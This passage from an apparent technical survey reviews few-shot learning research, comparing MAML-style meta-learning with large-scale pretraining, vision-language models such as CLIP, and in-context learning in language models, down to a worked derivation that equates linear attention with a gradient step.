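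Neural networks have another possible source of gain, which a model with one weight cannot show. Finn and colleagues trained a small network on sine waves of different heights and phases, then gave it a few points from a new wave. When the phases cover a full cycle, the training waves average to zero at every input, so joint training can do no better than output zero everywhere. Nichol and colleagues observed that a network trained with MAML or Reptile also outputs roughly zero before it adapts, but its internal features let it fit a new wave quickly. Many settings of the weights output zero, and all of them have the same joint loss, so joint training does not favour the ones that adapt quickly. In Finn and colleagues' test, the MAML network could infer half of a wave from points in the other half, while the jointly trained network overfitted to the points. In their simulated robot tasks,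 such as running forwards or backwards on demand, joint pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

In tasks like these, the same input calls for different outputs from one task to another, so researchers cannot merge the tasks into one large problem the way Tian and colleagues merged image classes.

### Good features or fast learning?

Finn and colleagues suggested two reasons MAML might work. The starting weights might be unusually sensitive, so that a small step changes the network's behaviour a lot. Or the network might already contain features that suit many tasks, and then adjusting little more than the top layer would be enough.

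Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested which of these was happening. They separated the network's last layer, the head, from the rest, the body, and checked whether the body changed when the network adapted to a task. The head has to change for every task because the numbers assigned to the classes change.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained a four-layer network with ordinary MAML, then froze some of its layers at test time. Freezing the whole body, meaning every layer except the final classifier (the head), lowered 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet only from 46.9% to 46.3%, and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. The paper also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through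 training.

If the body hardly adapts, the inner loop might not need to update it even during training. In the resulting method, which Raghu and colleagues called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), the inner loop updates only the head, while the outer loop still trains everything. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the two miniImageNet tests, did slightly better than MAML on Omniglot, and did about as well or better on three simple reinforcement learning tasks. It was about 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and four times as fast at test time. Raghu and colleagues could also discard the head after training and classify images by their similarity to the support images, as matching networks do. This scored 48.0% and 62.2% on the miniImageNet tests without updating any weights on the new task.

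These results explain why a fixed embedding could compete with MAML, but they do not show that any embedding would do. Raghu and colleagues also compared bodies trained in different ways, always using the similarity classifier at test time:

| How the body was trained | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classifier on all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
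| No training (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| Joint training on the small tasks, no inner loop | 26.5% | 34.2% |

Training with an inner loop on the head thus seems to have produced better features, even though the features barely changed during adaptation. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the ordinary classifier may have been weak. Its 5-shot score is about what Chen, Wang and colleagues' baseline reached before they augmented the training images. The last row of the table shows how badly joint training does when the class numbers conflict.

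The experiments also measured only what MAML did on two easy benchmarks, so they don't show what adaptation could do. In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) reversed ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop and adapting only the body. The network then has to learn a new task by moving its embeddings of each class towards the fixed output assigned to that class. With five examples per class, BOIL scored 66.5% on miniImageNet, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL in the same study. On a dataset of car models, the scores were 75.2%, 53.2% and 62.0% respectively. BOIL also did better when the training and test images came from different datasets, where reusable features should be scarcer. Oh and colleagues acknowledged that their settings suited BOIL, but reported that it stayed ahead when they tuned each method separately.

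*Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) raised a related objection, that the amount of reuse depends heavily on the benchmark, and tried to build a benchmark that required more adaptation. If the test classes resemble the training classes, features that work well for the training classes also work well for the test classes, so the inner loop has little to change.

### The defence of MAML

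The fullest defence came from Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*. They objected that earlier comparisons had often used different networks and training for meta-learning and pretraining. In their own comparison, on 21 few-shot benchmarks, they gave MAML and the pretrained classifier the same architecture and optimiser, and trained both until their losses stopped improving. At test time, they kept the pretrained network's embedding fixed and fitted a new final layer.

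They reported each result as an effect size, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of pretraining} - \text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{\text{pooled standard deviation across tasks}}$$

On miniImageNet, for instance, pretraining scored 71.9% and first-order MAML with five inner steps scored 68.5%. Accuracy varied by about eight points from task to task, so the effect size $d$, which is the gap divided by that variation, was about 0.4. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Miranda and colleagues chose this measure because, with hundreds of test tasks, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

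They also measured the diversity of each benchmark. For each task, they refit the final layer of a fixed network and estimated how much each of the network's weights matters for that task. The diversity coefficient is the average distance between the lists of estimates for two randomly chosen tasks. It was 0.119 for miniImageNet and 0.173 for Meta-Dataset. They set the threshold between low and high diversity at 0.146, roughly the average.

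On average, pretraining did better on low-diversity benchmarks (effect size 0.09) and MAML did better on high-diversity ones (0.105), but both differences are below the threshold for a small effect. In the high-diversity group, MAML was ahead in 18 comparisons and pretraining in 6, and the two differed by less than one percentage point in another 18.

This is good evidence against Miranda and colleagues' main target, the claim that pretraining always wins. The evidence that diversity determines which method wins is weaker. The averages leave out comparisons counted as "no difference". With all 42 high-diversity comparisons included, MAML's average lead shrinks from 0.105 to about 0.03. Half of its 18 wins came from a single mixture of four datasets, tested with networks of eight sizes. On Meta-Dataset itself, the leading method changed with the random seed and the number of inner steps.

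The small average difference on low-diversity benchmarks also hides large differences that cancel out. Pretraining beat first-order MAML by 92.8% to 85.6% on flowers and by 61.0% to 51.1% on textures, but lost by 59.2% to 65.9% on aircraft and by 78.7% to 82.9% on birds. Diversity does not explain these results. Aircraft and birds are less diverse than flowers and textures by the study's own measure, so the pattern within this group is the reverse of the expected one.

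Other findings on task diversity are mixed. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) reports that models did about as well when they repeatedly saw a limited set of tasks, and that sampling more varied tasks brought no significant gain and sometimes hurt performance. That study varied how tasks were drawn from a dataset, while Miranda and colleagues compared different datasets, so both results can be right. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile them. In its experiments, diverse sampling helped on one test set, where it favoured training tasks similar to the test tasks, and hurt on another, where it favoured dissimilar ones. Diversity may matter mostly because a wider range of training tasks is more likely to include some that resemble the test tasks.

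MAML can also clearly outperform joint pretraining when the comparison is fair and the problem suits it. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026), a model had to predict how neural activity responds to stimulation, after a short calibration in each new recording session. MAML was more accurate than joint pretraining with the same architecture and data at every calibration size. Joint pretraining was itself much better than training on one session alone.

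### What matched comparisons can show about large models

Like the earlier comparisons of episodes with ordinary training, Miranda and colleagues' design isolates the training objective by keeping the data the same. The objective made little difference on average for the networks they tested, which ranged from very small to about 51 million weights. But keeping the data the same removes the main advantage of pretraining, which in practice can use any large collection of labelled images, or text with no labels. Pretraining is also easier to run. MAML has to store extra gradients, and Miranda and colleagues, who acknowledged that it was harder to train, needed about a month to train their largest network on Meta-Dataset.

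They hypothesised that their results would hold for models of every size, arguing that apparent sudden jumps in the abilities of large models often disappear under a smoother measure of performance. But two methods can both improve smoothly at different rates. In their one experiment with a language model, they used GPT-2, with the first half of each text as the support set and the second half as the query set, and found no significant difference.

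Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, give a better idea of what happens as models grow, though only up to 570 million weights. They trained language models of four sizes, alternating ordinary next-word prediction with first-order MAML episodes in which the model had to work out which of 32 words was missing from a sentence. As in ANIL, the inner loop adapted only a small head. After the same number of steps, all four models had a lower training loss than their ordinary counterparts, but only the smallest, with 11 million weights, did better on new text. Its perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 787 to 422, while the largest model's rose from 50 to 67. When Africa and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model to find names of people, places and organisations, the episodes raised its score by a relative 5% or so on the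 main group of languages, and results for Tagalog and Cebuano were uneven.

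## How large pretrained vision models overtook the specialised methods

Miranda and colleagues held the training data fixed, but someone who needs a working classifier has no reason to do so. By 2021 Google had trained image networks on 300 million images, while miniImageNet's training classes contain 38,400. This raised the question of whether few-shot methods could keep up with plain classifiers trained on far more data.

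### Pretrained weights on Meta-Dataset

When Triantafillou and colleagues built Meta-Dataset in 2019, they let each meta-learner start either from random weights or from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They found that the pretrained start often helped on photographs of natural subjects, such as birds, fungi and flowers, but lowered accuracy on the line drawings in Omniglot and Quick Draw. MAML gained the most, perhaps because it is hard to train from scratch.

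One study compared episodic training with training networks as ordinary classifiers and then giving them each meta-learner's method of classifying at test time. Episodic training usually did slightly better when ImageNet was the only training data. When the networks were trained on all the available datasets, this advantage often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes lowered accuracy.

Specialised methods still did better overall. Proto-MAML, a hybrid that initialises MAML's final layer from the class averages of a prototypical network, had the best average rank. But on traffic signs, which no method had trained on, simply fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier scored 66.8%, while the best meta-learner trained on ImageNet scored 50.9%.

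### One test for two communities

Researchers in transfer learning, who pretrain a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it, had their own benchmarks and rarely used others. Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) tested transfer learning and meta-learning methods on the same benchmark, VTAB+MD, in *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches*.

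The MD half is Meta-Dataset, and the other half is the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. Some tasks use everyday photographs, some use specialised images such as satellite and medical ones, and others involve the structure of a scene, such as counting its objects. A thousand images is a lot by few-shot standards, amounting to ten per class in a task with 100 classes and 500 per class in a task with two.

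Merging Meta-Dataset and VTAB required some changes. Meta-Dataset had divided ImageNet's classes between training and testing, which made standard pretrained networks awkward to use, so the merged version uses ImageNet only for training. The flowers and textures datasets appeared in both benchmarks, so Dumoulin and colleagues kept each in only one. Meta-learners treat a VTAB task as a single large episode with 1,000 support images, while transfer methods fine-tune on each Meta-Dataset episode as a separate small dataset.

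The transfer method was Big Transfer, a Google recipe that pretrains a large classifier and then fine-tunes it with nearly the same settings for every task. On Meta-Dataset episodes, fine-tuning took 500 steps of gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The main network had 101 layers, each three times the usual width. It was compared with methods including prototypical networks, Proto-MAML, and two leading methods on Meta-Dataset, SUR and CrossTransformers. SUR trains a separate network on each training dataset and, for each new task, learns how much weight to give each network's features. CrossTransformers compares parts of the query image with matching parts of the support images, instead of comparing one embedding per image.

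When every method trained only on ImageNet, Big Transfer led all the others by at least 3.5 points on the Meta-Dataset tasks and 10.4 on VTAB. When it trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and the others used all of Meta-Dataset's training data, the leads were at least 7.8 and 14.4 points. (A table in the study's preprint, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021), puts the ImageNet-only lead on VTAB at 11.9 points, with 68.0% against 56.1%.)

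Extra data cannot explain the first two leads, since all the methods used the same images. Big Transfer had a much larger network than the other methods and a higher image resolution than most of them.

Size does not fully explain the VTAB result either, because Triantafillou and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline, with only 18 layers, also beat SUR on VTAB and beat CrossTransformers on everything except the everyday photographs. Researchers had trained the specialised methods and chosen their settings on Meta-Dataset, and the methods did poorly on tasks of a different kind. Proto-MAML was competitive on the specialised images but not elsewhere. Dumoulin and colleagues suspected that it took too few gradient steps on each new task, and that this hurt its performance more than its refined starting weights helped.

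### Where the specialised methods stayed ahead

Dumoulin and colleagues then shrank Big Transfer to the size that few-shot researchers typically used, with 18 layers and images of 126 by 126 pixels. SUR and CrossTransformers now beat it on Meta-Dataset, but it still beat both on VTAB. The sizes matched only loosely, because CrossTransformers had 34 layers and used 224-pixel images, while SUR had 18 layers and used 84-pixel images. With 50 layers and 224-pixel images, Big Transfer passed CrossTransformers on Meta-Dataset by 1.7 points, mostly by extending its lead on datasets where it was already ahead.

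Even the 101-layer network trained on JFT scored lower than both specialised methods on Omniglot and Quick Draw. On Omniglot, larger networks did worse than smaller ones. On traffic signs, accuracy fell as the pretraining data grew from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to 13 million and then 300 million.

SUR did well on the drawings because some of its networks had trained on other Omniglot characters and other quick sketches. CrossTransformers had trained only on ImageNet, like the smallest version of Big Transfer, so familiarity with drawings cannot explain why it beat the JFT model on Omniglot, Quick Draw and traffic signs. Comparing images part by part may suit characters and signs, or its episodic training may have helped, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

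Small design choices also mattered. Big Transfer replaces batch normalisation, a standard way of keeping a network's internal values in range, with a method that does not depend on which images share a batch. Putting batch normalisation back lowered accuracy on every Meta-Dataset source. When Dumoulin and colleagues compared two fine-tuning recipes using the same 18-layer design and resolution, each clearly beat the other on some datasets. Differences of a few points between published methods may therefore have little to do with the ideas the methods are named after.

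### What the 300 million images contributed

More pretraining data could improve few-shot accuracy in two ways. It might make the network better at learning new classes in general, or it might be more likely to include the test classes or similar ones.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested this by training a 50-layer Big Transfer network on three versions of JFT. The first was the full dataset. The second left out every image that also appeared in the Meta-Dataset tests (about 6,000 images, or 0.002% of the data). The third left out all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi (about 9 million images, or 3%).

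Removing the duplicates made almost no difference, so the network was not just recalling test images. Removing the related classes, which made up only 3% of the data, sharply lowered accuracy on aircraft and birds. That loss should hardly have mattered if pretraining had mainly taught a general skill of learning from examples. Much of the network's apparent ability to learn a new aircraft from a few photographs came from having already learned to tell many aircraft apart. JFT may even have included some of the classes that the benchmark treated as new.

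Fungi were an exception. According to the preprint, accuracy on them fell only from 56.0% to 54.9%. Guessing would get at most 20%, since a fungi episode has at least five classes. The network could evidently learn from the support images to tell kinds of fungi apart, even with no fungus class in its pretraining data. Coverage in the pretraining data therefore explains a good part of the advantage of large datasets, but general visual features also carried over.

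The specialised methods also depended on coverage, since their training and test classes usually came from the same dataset. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured how much this helped prototypical networks, matching networks and one similar method on eight datasets. Compared with learning from the support set alone, pretraining on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average, while pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.8.

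The choice of pretraining dataset made a large difference. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7% accuracy. Pretraining on each of seven outside datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so the best outside source beat the benchmark's own training data. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues could also estimate beforehand which source would suit a target by comparing descriptions of the images, and their choice was typically within 1.4 points of the best one.

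### Why episodic methods stayed small

An obvious response would have been to train the specialised methods on the same data with equally large networks. Episodes made this difficult.

In ordinary training, each image contributes its own term to the loss, so a hundred chips can each process a few images, compute gradients separately and add them up. In an episode, the loss on every query image depends on all the support images, for example through the class averages. Engineers therefore cannot simply split the support images across chips as independent batches. Training must also keep intermediate results for all the support images until the backward pass.

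Meta-training a deep network on large images takes a lot of memory. A Meta-Dataset episode can have 500 support images and, with 50 classes, another 500 query images. An image 224 pixels wide has about seven times as many pixels as one 84 pixels wide, and a deeper network stores more intermediate results per image. Triantafillou and colleagues often ran out of memory when they tried the full version of MAML on Meta-Dataset. Researchers mostly kept the images and networks small to save memory. CrossTransformers, the most ambitious exception, needed custom code to spread its 34-layer network over several chips.

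The full-size comparison put a large network against small ones, and Dumoulin and colleagues left open whether a meta-learner of equal size, trained on JFT, would do as well as Big Transfer. They enlarged SUR to 50 layers and 224-pixel images, which added about 5 points on VTAB and less than 1 on Meta-Dataset. But SUR trains its networks as ordinary classifiers, so this result is only weak evidence of how episodic training behaves at scale.

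### Pretraining, episodes and fine-tuning in sequence

Another option was to pretrain first and add episodes afterwards, as Chen, Liu and colleagues had done with small networks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*. They took a network pretrained on outside images, trained it further as a prototypical network on the benchmark's own classes, and then fine-tuned it on each test task's support set, using randomly altered copies of the support images as stand-in queries.

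The default network was a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. It was pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs using DINO, a method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph.

On Meta-Dataset, the transformer scored 52.8% when trained only on episodes, below the 63.3% of an older 18-layer network trained the same way. It scored 67.4% with pretraining alone and 78.4% with pretraining followed by training on episodes. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 83.1%.

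Fine-tuning helped most on the two datasets left out of training, where it raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 75.7%, but the learning rate had to suit each kind of image. With one fixed rate for all, overall accuracy was lower than without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues chose the rate using five extra tasks from each dataset, so the method needs slightly more labelled data than a single support set.

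The episodic step also added 13 points on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of tiny photographs, in its 5-way 5-shot test. But the step also gave the network labelled images of the same kind as the test images, and the gains may have come from those images rather than from training on episodes. Hu and colleagues compared the step with skipping it, but not with ordinary training on the same labelled images.

On miniImageNet, pretraining alone reached 97.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks, compared with about 80% for the 12-layer networks in earlier baseline studies. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the unlabelled ImageNet photographs used for pretraining included the test classes. Hu and colleagues replied that a network pretrained on a separate photo collection did about as well after episodic training. They added that the overlap matters for comparing learning algorithms, but not for someone who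 only wants a classifier from a few labelled examples.

A larger transformer averaged 84.8% on Meta-Dataset, compared with 78.1% for the best earlier method listed, an 18-layer network with small added layers for each task. Much of that lead came from the newer design. With an older 50-layer network, the same three steps averaged 77.6%, slightly below the specialised method. Omniglot and Quick Draw remained exceptions, as in 2021. The larger transformer scored 91.8% on Omniglot and 80.2% on Quick Draw, below the best earlier scores of 95.0% and 82.5%.

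Hu and colleagues advised practitioners that a bigger pretraining dataset or a newer network would probably help them more than the latest few-shot algorithm, and would be much easier to set up. Consistent with this advice, the dominant approach in a public competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference was to fine-tune a network without any episodic meta-learning (El Baz, Ullah and colleagues, 2022, *Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge*).

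### When a class name replaces the examples

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, can classify images without labelled examples. OpenAI trained an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To tell giraffes from teapots, the user embeds the phrases "a photo of a giraffe" and "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP assigns each image to the phrase with the closer embedding. This is called zero-shot classification, and Snell and colleagues had already tried it on a smaller scale.

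CLIP's creators compared classification from class names alone with linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this comparison the names were about as accurate as a probe with four labelled images per class. Switching from names to one or two images per class could lower accuracy, because an ordinary probe learns from scratch and ignores the information in the names. On a standard set of eleven datasets, CLIP scores 65.1% from names, while a linear probe scores 45.8% with one image per class, 68.0% with four and 78.8% with sixteen.

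Bensaid and colleagues put a number on the value of a name. They assumed that the embeddings of a class's images scatter around the class's true centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the embedding of its name misses that centre with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the centre is then

$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\, t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the $n$ labelled images and $t$ is the embedding of the name. This is the class average of a prototypical network, with the name counted as $\kappa$ extra images. For CLIP, the best value of $\kappa$ was 4. With one labelled image the name therefore gets 80% of the weight, and with sixteen it gets 20%. For some newer models the best value was 8. It was only 1 for a strong image network whose text component had trained on relatively few captions.

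### Everyday images in 2026

The same study shows how far the field had moved by November 2026. Its eleven datasets cover subjects such as food, pets, cars, textures and human actions, and a method has to choose among all of a dataset's classes at once (ImageNet has 1,000). Bensaid and colleagues froze a recent image-and-text model, PE-Core-L, and fitted a linear probe that also used the class names. This took seconds on a consumer graphics card.

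| Method | No images | 1 per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probe without names | – | 45.8% | 78.8% |
| CLIP, linear probe with names | 65.3% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| CLIP, best published result of any method | – | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3, linear probe without names | – | 62.0% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core-L, linear probe with names | 83.8% | 87.1% | 91.4% |

Researchers had spent five years devising ways to adapt CLIP from a few images, and on CLIP the best of these clearly beat the simple probe. When Bensaid and colleagues re-ran several of them on PE-Core-L's embeddings, none beat the probe. The best reached 85.2% with one image per class and 91.0% with sixteen. DINOv3, which learns from images alone, nearly matched the best CLIP result at sixteen images without using class names. Dhillon and colleagues had found earlier that adaptation methods helped less when the embedding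 was better.

High scores on these datasets still do not show how well a model learns something new. PE-Core-L had almost certainly trained on pictures of many of the same foods, pets and cars, and nobody has repeated the JFT experiment by removing those pictures from its training data.

Multimodal chat models, which accept both images and text, can also take labelled pictures in the prompt, but this worked poorly in the open models that researchers had tested. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) note that such models trail methods based on CLIP, even though many of them contain CLIP's image network, and that their accuracy drops quickly as the prompt includes more classes and examples.

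The useful information was still inside Qwen2-VL, a small open model. De Senneville and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each of its 784 attention heads on 1,000 10-way 4-shot tasks. An attention head is a component that gathers information from other parts of the input. About a quarter of the heads did better than the model's final embedding, a handful of them by more than ten points. The researchers then built a classifier that picks the best heads for each task and compares new images with the class averages in each one. It set new records on twelve datasets with no further training. Qwen2-VL is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these results show little about how well those models classify from a prompt.

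### Medical, satellite and crop images

Specialised adaptation still helps on images unlike those in the pretraining data. The usual test has four datasets: chest X-rays, skin lesions, satellite scenes and diseased crops. Here are 5-way 5-shot scores, where guessing gets 20%:

| Method | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Satellite | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, 10 layers | 24.1% | 39.6% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
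| Hu and colleagues' three steps, small transformer | 27.3% | 50.1% | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| CLIP with learned prompts | 22.3% | 46.7% | 88.8% | 93.2% |
| CLIP with LoRA | 24.4% | 50.7% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| CLIP with LoRA and corrected attention | 25.8% | 56.0% | 93.4% | 96.9% |

The first two rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the CLIP results come from *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Pretrained models brought large gains on satellite and crop images and moderate ones on skin lesions. On chest X-rays, every method did only slightly better than guessing with five examples per class. With 50 per class, Hu and colleagues' network reached 41.4%.

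The choice of adaptation method matters here. Learned prompts leave CLIP's weights unchanged and add trainable vectors to its input and layers, while LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the weights. Prompts usually do better on everyday images, but across these four datasets LoRA averaged 66.0% and prompts 62.8%. Zhao and colleagues traced the reversal to CLIP's attention. On unfamiliar images, the part of the network that summarises the picture attends mostly to itself and too little to the informative regions, and LoRA corrects this more than prompts do.

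The paper's method uses the text network to redirect the summary towards relevant regions and adds a loss term that pulls images and text closer together. It raised LoRA's average by two points. About half of the gain came from richer class descriptions written by a language model, and the rest from the new components.

Research on these images still uses tests inherited from meta-learning. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026), which also adapts CLIP to these four datasets, averages its results across 800 five-way episodes in its one-shot test and 400 in its five-shot test. It compares conditions on identical episodes, so a lucky draw of images cannot favour one of them.

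Another option is to continue pretraining on the new kind of image. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continued training a general image network on unlabelled images from the target domain, then added a training signal from the images' metadata. On a collection of satellite images, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.1% with the images alone and to 36.8% with the metadata. This approach addresses the same kind of gap in coverage that Dumoulin and colleagues created by removing aircraft and birds from JFT, although this was not a few-shot test.

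## In-context learning in language models

A pretrained image network needs a separate procedure, such as a linear probe or fine-tuning, to turn a few labelled examples into a classifier. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, needed no such procedure. The user typed some examples and a new case into the prompt, the model's input, and the model continued the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model's weights do not change during it.

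### How GPT-3 did new tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, solely to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Given "cheese → fromage, bread → pain, milk →", such a model should continue with "lait", because a text that begins by pairing English words with their French translations would probably continue the pattern.

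Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added a single worked example, and few-shot prompts added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
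| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 85.6% |

On the three question-answering tests, the earlier systems had trained on the task itself and could also search a collection of documents.

The value of examples varied widely across tasks. They nearly tripled accuracy on WebQuestions, perhaps because its questions or the style of its answers were unlike GPT-3's training data, and made almost no difference on HellaSwag. On LAMBADA, several fill-in-the-blank examples helped mostly by showing that the passage must end after exactly one more word, which a language model cannot infer from the passage alone.

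OpenAI also trained seven models smaller than GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Greater size therefore seemed to improve a model's use of examples as well as its general knowledge. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and logical inference, and later models surpassed it long ago.

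### Whether this counts as meta-learning

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in the vocabulary of meta-learning. Pretraining was the outer loop, and the model's processing of a single prompt was the inner loop. One document can contain several instances of the same small task, so a model that picks up the task from the first few will predict the rest better. The pretraining objective makes the parallel visible:

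$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\Big[\sum_t -\log P_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big]$$

In next-token prediction, the tokens so far, $x_1$ to $x_t$, act as a support set, and the next token acts as a query. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that some in-context learning follows from this objective and need not be a mysterious effect of scale. If a text comes from one of many sources and stays with it, as a French novel stays in French, a good predictor has to work out the source from the opening.

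But nobody samples tasks for a language model, and most documents are not lists of examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in pretraining, and used "meta-learning" to cover both. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to judge how far the abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning. (Usage is not settled either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a "static form of metalearning", because the weights do not change, and swaps the names of the two loops.)

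### Learning a function in one pass

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, took language out of the problem. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on sequences of numbers. For each sequence they drew a random linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$ of 20 numbers, and listed random inputs with their outputs. The transformer $M_\theta$ had to predict every output from the pairs before it:

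$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1})-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

This resembles next-token training on texts made entirely of examples. It is also plainly meta-learning, with a new function in every episode.

Twenty examples determine such a function exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, makes no error with that many. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memory cannot explain this accuracy, because the transformer was trained on 32 million functions, and even the closest of them to a new function would leave an error of about 0.2.

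The same method worked for harder functions. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues gave it only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees use. The transformer presumably did better because it had trained on many similar trees, which gave it the kind of prior that Finn and Levine hoped meta-learning would supply.

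The transformer's learned method was more robust to changes in the function's weights than to changes in the inputs. With 40 examples, tripling the weights raised the error to 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, likewise found that transformers performed well under mild changes from their training distribution but got worse under severe ones.

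### A gradient step inside attention

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for in-context learning. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every key and adds up the values, weighted by these products. Standard attention applies a softmax to the products first, but von Oswald and colleagues mostly studied linear attention, which omits that step.

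Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. An ordinary learner could fit the model $y=wx$ by gradient descent, starting from $w=0$, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2$$

With $N=2$, the gradient at $w=0$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4)=-5$. A step of size 0.4 moves the weight to $0.4\cdot 5=2$, and the prediction is $2\cdot 3=6$.

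Linear attention can get the same answer without ever computing a weight. Let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, the values the outputs 2 and 4, and the query 3. The layer computes

$$\frac{0.4}{2}\big(2\cdot(1\cdot 3)+4\cdot(2\cdot 3)\big)=0.2\cdot 30=6$$

The results agree for any examples, because the two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication:

$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

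Here $\eta$ is the step size and $x_q$ is the query input. Gradient descent builds the weight on the left and then applies it to $x_q$, while attention compares each example with the query, much as matching networks did with images in 2016.

The step reaches exactly the right function only because a step size of 0.4 suits these inputs. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, it would overshoot to $w=4$ and predict 12. A trained layer therefore has to store a step size that suits typical inputs. This may help explain why Garg and colleagues' transformer tolerated larger weights much better than larger inputs.

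Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and compared its predictions on 10,000 new tasks with those from one gradient step. The two were almost identical, and after rescaling, the layer's weights matched the ones worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

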